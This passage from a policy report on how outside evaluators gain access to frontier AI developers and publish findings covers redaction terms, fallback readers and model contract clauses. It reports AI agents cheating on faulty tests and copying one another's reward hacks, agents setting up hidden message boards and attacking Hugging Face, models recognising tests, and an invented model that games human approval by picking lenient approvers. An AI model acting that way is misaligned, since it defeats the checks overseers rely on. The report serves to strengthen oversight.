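METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore learned that METR saw no bottlenecks but couldn't examine the evidence in detail. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

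Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers speed up. This is a stronger argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because METR was studying whether AI progress might be running out of control, and publishing ways to make it faster could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

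Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, she wrote, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets rival companies learn from each other's safety work and lets outsiders see which evaluators are competent. She thought a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret the incident about as well as she could. The same was not true of the November assessment, even though METR had unprecedented access to Anthropic's data.

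As access gets deeper, more of what an evaluator learns is secret, so a smaller share of it may be published. If a drafter negotiates better access without also negotiating better publication terms, the evaluator may be able to publish very little of what it learns.

### Redaction terms compared

| | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions |
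| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Only what protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | The letter calls for transparency about methods, findings, access and terms |

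The right of evaluators to disclose that a redaction affected their conclusions is valuable. Suppose 10 of 100 evaluations find a serious new capability, and developers remove the finding from six of those reports without a trace. Readers then see 96 reports with no serious finding, but six of them, or one in 16, originally had one. If evaluators can disclose the effect of the redactions, readers can at least tell those six from the other 90.

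Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, forbid redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful but hard to enforce, since nearly anything embarrassing about an unreleased model is also confidential. The terms also let OpenAI "request" redactions, including of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It is unclear from the quoted summary who has the final decision when Apollo objects.

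Apollo can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for three weeks in May. Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as a log. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing a correct one if OpenAI doesn't confirm it and no record of the event survives. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers will learn more if Apollo can also say what the information was about.

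In its letter, the Forum asks for a "time-limited redaction process". This probably means that the company would have a limited time to request redactions, which would stop it from delaying a report indefinitely. The redacted material would not necessarily become public later. A drafter who wants that would need to add an expiry date for the redactions. The Forum's list of permitted grounds for redaction might not have changed the November report much, since Anthropic could argue that its research methods are a critical intellectual property interest.

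A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report, so METR could see what readers would miss. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had requested comment, yet relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to omit that evidence. Publication terms should therefore cover what a developer leaves out of its own safety reports as well as what it removes from the evaluator's.

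### Why new capabilities are the likeliest to disappear

A right to redact "any non-public information" has little effect on a report about familiar abilities. If an evaluator finds that a model writes convincing phishing emails, the report can explain the result using the extensive published research on phishing. But almost everything about a new ability is non-public, including its existence, and could therefore be redacted.

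A new ability is also more likely to have commercial value. If a model suddenly becomes better at designing experiments, the explanation may be a training method that competitors would want to copy. Describing a dangerous ability may be enough to help someone reproduce it. Governments had a similar worry when they kept Novichok structures off a public list for years.

An unfamiliar capability is also harder to summarize safely. For a familiar risk, an evaluator can report a score on a well-known benchmark and leave out the details, but an unfamiliar capability has no benchmark, so the details may be the only way to explain it. METR had this problem at Anthropic, where it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

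These are often good reasons to keep something from the public for a while, but much weaker reasons to keep it from everyone outside the company.

### Fallback readers

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested METR's full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

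Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public report, but said this didn't rule out sharing it confidentially with a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, because a confidential reader wouldn't reveal Anthropic's methods to its competitors. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, since a parliamentary committee isn't set up to guard an AI company's most valuable secrets. Both sides would have been better off if the agreement with METR had named a reader and set the conditions for reading in advance.

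| Possible reader | What it could do with the evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's board | Order the company to change course | Its members may share the company's commercial interests |
| A government testing body, such as CAISI or UK AISI | Check the technical reasoning with its own experts | It may have no power to make the company act |
| A regulator, such as the European Commission | Demand more information and impose fines | Its power depends on its own law and territory |
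| A committee of legislators | Hold hearings and propose laws | It has few technical staff and a higher risk of leaks |
| A second evaluator | Repeat the analysis | It may depend on the same developer for future access |

In its letter, the Forum asks companies to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards. That is a good minimum, because managers may soften a finding before the board hears it. But a board is a poor choice as the last to receive evidence that a whole industry is moving too fast, because slowing down would cost its company money. A government testing body is probably the best first choice outside the company, because its staff can understand the evidence and are used to handling secrets.

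Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena has the force of law, but legislators have to know there is something worth demanding before they issue one. They knew in this case because METR could disclose that the redactions mattered. If the agreement had also kept the redactions secret, nobody would have known to ask.

A contract could set out the publication terms as follows:

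> (1) The Developer may request redactions within ten working days of receiving a report. It shall give a reason for each, which must be trade secrets, security, privacy or public safety. The Review Panel shall decide any dispute within five working days. (2) The Evaluator may always publish its conclusions, its confidence in them, the general subject of each redaction, and whether a redaction affects a conclusion. (3) If a redaction affects a conclusion about serious harm, the Evaluator shall give the full report to the Developer's board and the Named Government Reader within two working days. (4) A redaction to protect a trade secret expires after nine months unless the Panel renews it. The Panel shall review every other redaction once a year. (5) Terms (2) and (3) also apply to evidence that the Developer shows the Evaluator but leaves out of its own published safety reports.

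The fourth term treats the two kinds of secret differently because most training methods in this fast-moving field lose much of their commercial value within a year, whereas instructions for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades. The nine-month period is a guess, and a developer with a long-lasting advantage will argue for a longer one.

The third term could backfire by leading a developer to show the evaluator less. A developer that expects a government to read everything may keep its most sensitive forecasts out of documents, or hold back material it would otherwise have shared voluntarily. Naming one reader with strong security, and limiting the term to serious harm, should make this less likely. The parties can also let the government reader study the report on the developer's premises, so that no copy leaves the building.

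## Testing a draft against capabilities its authors did not foresee

Drafters learn from past failures, so a new access agreement will usually look good against the incidents they had in mind. Trying it on surprises they didn't know about is a much better test.

### A test with a fixed date

Choose a date in the past, such as 31 January 2026, and write the clauses using only what people knew that day. Then list the surprises since then and ask four questions about each:

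- Does any clause give the evaluator the access she needs to investigate it?
- How many days does that access take?
- Who could block it?
- Could she report what she found?

A draft can do well on one question and still fail. For example, the right to read agents' transcripts after 40 days would not help much during a three-day attack.

Hindsight is the main difficulty. Someone who knows about the attack on Hugging Face will struggle to write a January draft that ignores groups of agents. The test can instead use a real agreement signed before the attack, or someone else can choose the capabilities to test against while the drafter writes down in advance how each clause should perform. Evaluators already plan their own tests in advance. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post about the British institute's first year, describes approving the experiments and a draft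 report before the model arrives.

The test should also include months when nothing is wrong. A draft that gave the evaluator access to everything would pass every test that contained a problem, so the drafter has to account for the burden that access imposes in those months.

### An illustrative composite draft

The following illustrative draft combines the main approaches in plain words. A real contract would also need definitions, liability terms, security rules and a notice period for withdrawal.

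> (1) The Evaluator may investigate whether any model that the Developer trains or uses, alone or in groups, could cause serious harm, including in ways that neither party has thought of. (2) The Evaluator has at least the access of the Developer's risk-assessment and alignment staff, including any access they had on the date of an incident. (3) The Developer shall provide white-box access within 14 days if a test score reaches an agreed level, a test becomes too easy to measure the model, the Developer prevents a test, or a model enters a system without permission. No test result reduces access. (4) The Developer shall reserve 0.1% of its computing power for the Evaluator, and may use it until the Evaluator asks for it. (5) The Developer shall report, within five working days, anything that might change the assessment of a model's risks. (6) The Developer shall provide any other relevant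 model, record or system within 24 hours of a written request with reasons, and shall preserve related records immediately. (7) A request under (6) stands unless the Review Panel stops it within 12 hours. Existing access continues during any dispute. (8) The Evaluator may always publish its conclusions, any refusal of access, and whether a redaction affects a conclusion. If a redaction affects a conclusion about serious harm, a named government reader receives the full report.

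The last sentence of the third term addresses evaluation awareness. If good scores reduced auditors' access, a model that behaved well only during tests would receive less scrutiny.

### Four drafts against the known cases

The three simpler drafts use ideas available in January 2026. The fixed list gives the evaluator the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed, for 20 business days before a release. That list was fairly generous, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access without that level's extras as typical of outside evaluations.

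The triggers-only draft gives the evaluator monthly black-box tests of every model in use, and white-box access 14 days after a model scores high in biology, cyberattack or automated research. The parity-only draft gives the evaluator the same access as the developer's risk-assessment staff. Under all three drafts, the developer can redact any non-public information, and the evaluator can reveal only that the developer redacted something.

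| | Fixed list | Triggers only | Staff parity only | Composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models recognise tests without saying so | No access to internal activity | By luck, 14 to 45 days after another ability reaches its level | Results at once, but tools only if the risk team has them | At once |
| Agents set up message boards during training, May 2026 | No | No | At once, if the risk team can read training transcripts | At once |
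| Agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model | Perhaps, in 14 to 45 days, if the model's cyberattack score is high enough | Transcripts at once, but not the locked model | Transcripts at once, and the locked model in a day, on paper |
| AI speeds up research at Anthropic, by October 2026 | No | Perhaps, but to the model and not the company's records | At once | At once |
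| Who could block access | The developer, by refusing to amend the list | The developer, by disputing a score | The developer, by changing what its staff can reach | The panel, or a developer willing to break the agreement |
| What the evaluator could report | Whatever survives redaction | Whatever survives redaction | Whatever survives redaction | Its conclusions, any refusal, and the effect of redactions |

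Staff parity alone does nearly as well as the composite draft on access. The composite draft's main advantages are that it covers a model staff can no longer use and protects the evaluator's right to report.

"At once" means only that the evaluator may look. The actual investigators received the fuller set of transcripts 33 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with standing access could have started much earlier, but she would have had to find the right transcripts among a huge number of others.

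A trigger also depends on somebody noticing the event. A model gained administrator access to OpenAI's package repository on 26 June, so the composite draft would have entitled the evaluator to white-box access within 14 days, by 10 July, one day before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the clause would have helped only if somebody noticed the intrusion when it happened. OpenAI's technical report also mentions an outage in early July, after agents compromised the repository. If staff had counted the 14 days from the outage, access would have arrived after the last meaningful attack.

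The draft can also be checked against METR's proposals for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar events. The composite draft covers most of this, but its short-notice term doesn't mention interviews. The evaluator can interview staff only if the risk or alignment teams could interview them, so a drafter should add "or person" to the sixth term.

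METR would also like ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. For a large model, that could mean repeating an expensive part of training, so a reserve of 0.1% might not be enough.

The composite draft has an unfair advantage in the table because it includes terms written in response to these cases. For example, the words "on the date of an incident" were added because OpenAI cut off access to its model. The draft's good results show that its terms fit together, but not that they would work on a new case.

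### Vaid's study of cheating between agents

A study from November 2026 is a better test because it didn't shape the draft. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code always failed because one of the expected answers was wrong. The instructions banned code written specifically to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

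Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a shared file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

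Those two groups weren't random, so part of the gap may come from problems on which cheating was easier. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the file. For the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was already high, probably because the instructions explained that passing the visible tests meant acceptance. In a separate experiment, that explanation by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

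Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A warning from an honest agent helped much more when it came before the system had accepted a cheat.

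The results may not generalize, because about 80% of the 20,111 agents used the same model, every task was a programming problem, and most experiments began with a planted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so an evaluator who happened to choose that problem would have found no violations.

### Would access to one model have revealed it?

An evaluator who gave gpt-5.6-luna the task by itself would have seen occasional cheating and probably moved on. Access to that one model could still have been enough without a real team, because in many of the experiments the "teammate" was a text file, which any evaluator with black-box access could write.

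She also needed a model that would copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An evaluator who worked only with Anthropic could have run the same experiment and concluded that agents don't copy cheats. That doesn't mean Claude models are always safer in this respect, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

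Vaid used the companies' ordinary commercial interfaces and needed no access agreement, so deeper access would not have solved the discovery problem. White-box work helped only with the explanation. In a small open model, a probe showed that the internal representation of an accepted cheat somewhat resembled that of permission to cheat.

The fixed list therefore does about as well as the composite draft here, provided it lets the evaluator write her own instructions and files. It would do worse if it named the tests in advance. A drafter might take them from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. The guide is not meant to cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, which are left to other documents, so an agreement limited to the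 tests it covers would exclude Vaid's experiment.

The composite draft becomes more useful after the discovery. Vaid's study doesn't show how often agents inside a company copy one another's cheats. To find that out, an evaluator needs the company's shared files and logs, which she should get at once under the staff parity floor. She could also repeat the experiment on unreleased models. If each session used 50,000 tokens, all 20,111 sessions would use about a billion tokens, which would take about 25 minutes at the Hugging Face investigators' original limit of 40 million tokens a minute.

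This case is only partly independent of the draft, because the words "alone or in groups" came from the Hugging Face incident, which had a similar cause. The designers of the cyber evaluation OpenAI was running estimate that 30–40% of the targets couldn't be broken in the permitted way, so many of the agents in that evaluation also had tasks they could complete only by cheating.

The study suggests one change to the fifth term, which should explicitly include failed attempts. A developer could read the term as covering only misbehaviour that succeeded, but rejected cheats also spread in the study.

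### An invented ability: choosing the approver

An invented case can test a draft on something nobody has seen. Suppose a developer requires a person to approve certain actions by its AI agents, such as pausing a monitor or starting a large experiment. Any of 12 employees can approve a request, and the agents can read the history of past decisions.

A new model learns to predict which employee is most likely to approve each request, and sends the request to that person. It gets 90% of its requests approved, compared with 60% if it chose approvers at random. In a month with 1,000 requests, 300 more actions go ahead. The model never lies in a request, never enters a system without permission, and doesn't try to hide what it is doing.

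Under the fixed list, the evaluator cannot see this because her test environment has no employees in it. The triggers-only draft also fails to catch it, because no benchmark measures the ability and every action has a genuine approval. Managers might even take the higher approval rate as a sign that the agents are making better requests.

Under staff parity, the evaluator can probably read the approval records. A sample of them won't reveal much, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. She has to compare how often each employee approves requests and notice that the agents favour those who approve most often.

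If she notices, she can check with an experiment. The company sends 50 requests to randomly chosen employees and lets the agents choose who receives another 50. She would expect about 30 approvals in the first group and 45 in the second, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. At 1,000 requests a month, this takes about three days.

The composite draft doesn't clearly entitle her to that experiment. The sixth term covers models, records and systems, but she is asking the company to change how its employees work for a few days. The drafter could fix this by adding "or reasonable experiment" and letting the panel decide what is reasonable. It is much harder to write a term that makes somebody suspicious of a rising approval rate.

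A made-up case is weaker evidence than a real one because its inventor can make it as easy or difficult as they like, so a drafter should collect several made-up cases from people who haven't read the draft. Staff who run the company's everyday processes may invent better cases than AI researchers, since they know which checks depend on habit.

### What each draft costs

Published figures cover only part of the cost, so the estimates below are rough. They assume one developer, four new models a year, and two surprises a year that need a long investigation.

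| Activity | Evaluator days | Computing | Company staff days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing one new model before release | 60 (three people for 20 days) | $100,000 | 15 |
| One monthly test | 10 (two people for a week) | $25,000 | 2 |
| One long investigation | 60 | $400,000 | 20 |
| Three resident evaluators for a year | 660 | $660,000 | 96 |
| Building a white-box channel | – | – | 100 |
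| A year of reports, urgent requests and disputes | – | – | 80 |

The monthly figure for evaluators is consistent with AISI's early experience, when its lightest tests took a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and reporting. The computing figure for an investigation comes from the Hugging Face case, where Wijk and colleagues estimate they used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. With three investigators, that is roughly $22,000 per person per day on site. The other figures are assumptions that a drafter should replace with the parties' own.

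| Draft | Evaluator days a year | Computing a year | Company staff days a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list | 240 | $0.4 million | 60 |
| Triggers only | 240 | $1.1 million | 164 |
| Staff parity only | 660 | $0.7 million | 96 |
| Composite | 900 | $1.8 million | 340 |

The fixed list requires few resources partly because it gives the evaluator no right to investigate the two surprises. Under staff parity alone, the residents investigate them in their ordinary working time, with whatever computing power staff can use.

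The composite draft requires about four full-time evaluators per developer, so covering six developers would take about 25. Finding enough evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, and few people have the skills for this work.

The table counts only the computing power the evaluator uses. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the 0.1% reserve would be worth $10 million. Letting the developer use idle capacity could therefore greatly reduce the real cost.

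If there were six surprises a year instead of two, the triggers-only draft would need twice as many evaluator days, while the composite draft would need 27% more. Residents use many evaluator days even when there are few surprises, but they make a year with many surprises easier to manage.

An evaluator that can't afford residents should still ask for the broad purpose, the duty to report new evidence, the dispute default and the reporting terms. These provisions take up almost none of its time until they are needed.

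### Where the composite draft still fails

An evaluator with access to almost everything would probably still miss the invented ability, much as the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed what the corrosion meant. More evaluators, or evaluators with different backgrounds, would be more likely to find it.

The draft's process is also too slow to stop a fast incident. Agents set up their main message board on July 8, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents developed a universal way to cheat within four hours. By July 11, the agents were attacking Hugging Face. An evaluator with perfect access might have seen this happening, but the draft gives her no way to shut the agents down. She would have to phone somebody who could, so the agreement should name a person at the developer who answers at any hour.

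A public authority has more power, though not necessarily over unreleased models. Under the European Commission's July regulation, officials can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before they open formal proceedings, if they have initial evidence that the company has broken the law. A market ban would have done nothing about OpenAI's prototype, which had not been released.

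The draft also deals poorly with an ability that appears only when two companies' agents interact. Suppose one developer's agents leave instructions on a public website and another's follow them. Each evaluator can see only one side of what happened, and neither panel can order the other company to provide records. The parties could let their evaluators share security findings if both developers agreed.

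### The term a developer could most reasonably refuse

Developers will dislike paying for the reserve and having evaluators in the building, but they can undo both if the arrangement goes badly, unlike the disclosure of a secret. The sixth and seventh terms together could oblige a company to show its most valuable training method to an outsider within a day because three panel members were too busy to object. A developer that fully supported outside evaluation could still reasonably refuse that.

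Evaluators can offer some reassurance about confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. These restrictions limit leaks, but evaluators still remember what they have seen.

A fair compromise is to let the developer put a small number of training methods on a sealed list before the agreement starts. A request involving a listed method would wait until the panel actively approved it, with a limit of five working days. The developer would still have to preserve the records immediately. The panel should check the list at the beginning, since a company could otherwise list much of its research.

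This concession would have done little harm in the known cases. Neither the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack nor a log of who approved an agent's request is a training method. The concession could have delayed some of the evidence about faster research at Anthropic by a week, which is tolerable in an assessment that lasted more than two months.

### Warning signs in a draft

A draft may have one or two of these problems for a good reason, but the drafter should be able to explain that reason.

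- The evaluator may use only tests named in the agreement, or has to get each new test approved.
- She may test copies of a model only one at a time, or can't write the files and messages that they see.
- A good test result reduces her access.
- Her rights depend on an event that only the developer can notice and report.
- The developer has to report successful misbehaviour but not failed attempts.
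- Her access matches that of a team that the developer could reorganise or exclude from a project.
- She can read the company's records but can't ask for an experiment on how the company works.
- A deadline starts only when the developer accepts that a request is valid.
- Nobody outside the developer can settle a dispute before the evaluation ends.
- She can't reveal that the developer refused access, or that a redaction changed what readers can conclude.
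- The budget pays for scheduled tests but gives nobody time to look around when nothing seems wrong.
- The authors have tried the draft only on incidents they already knew about when they wrote it.
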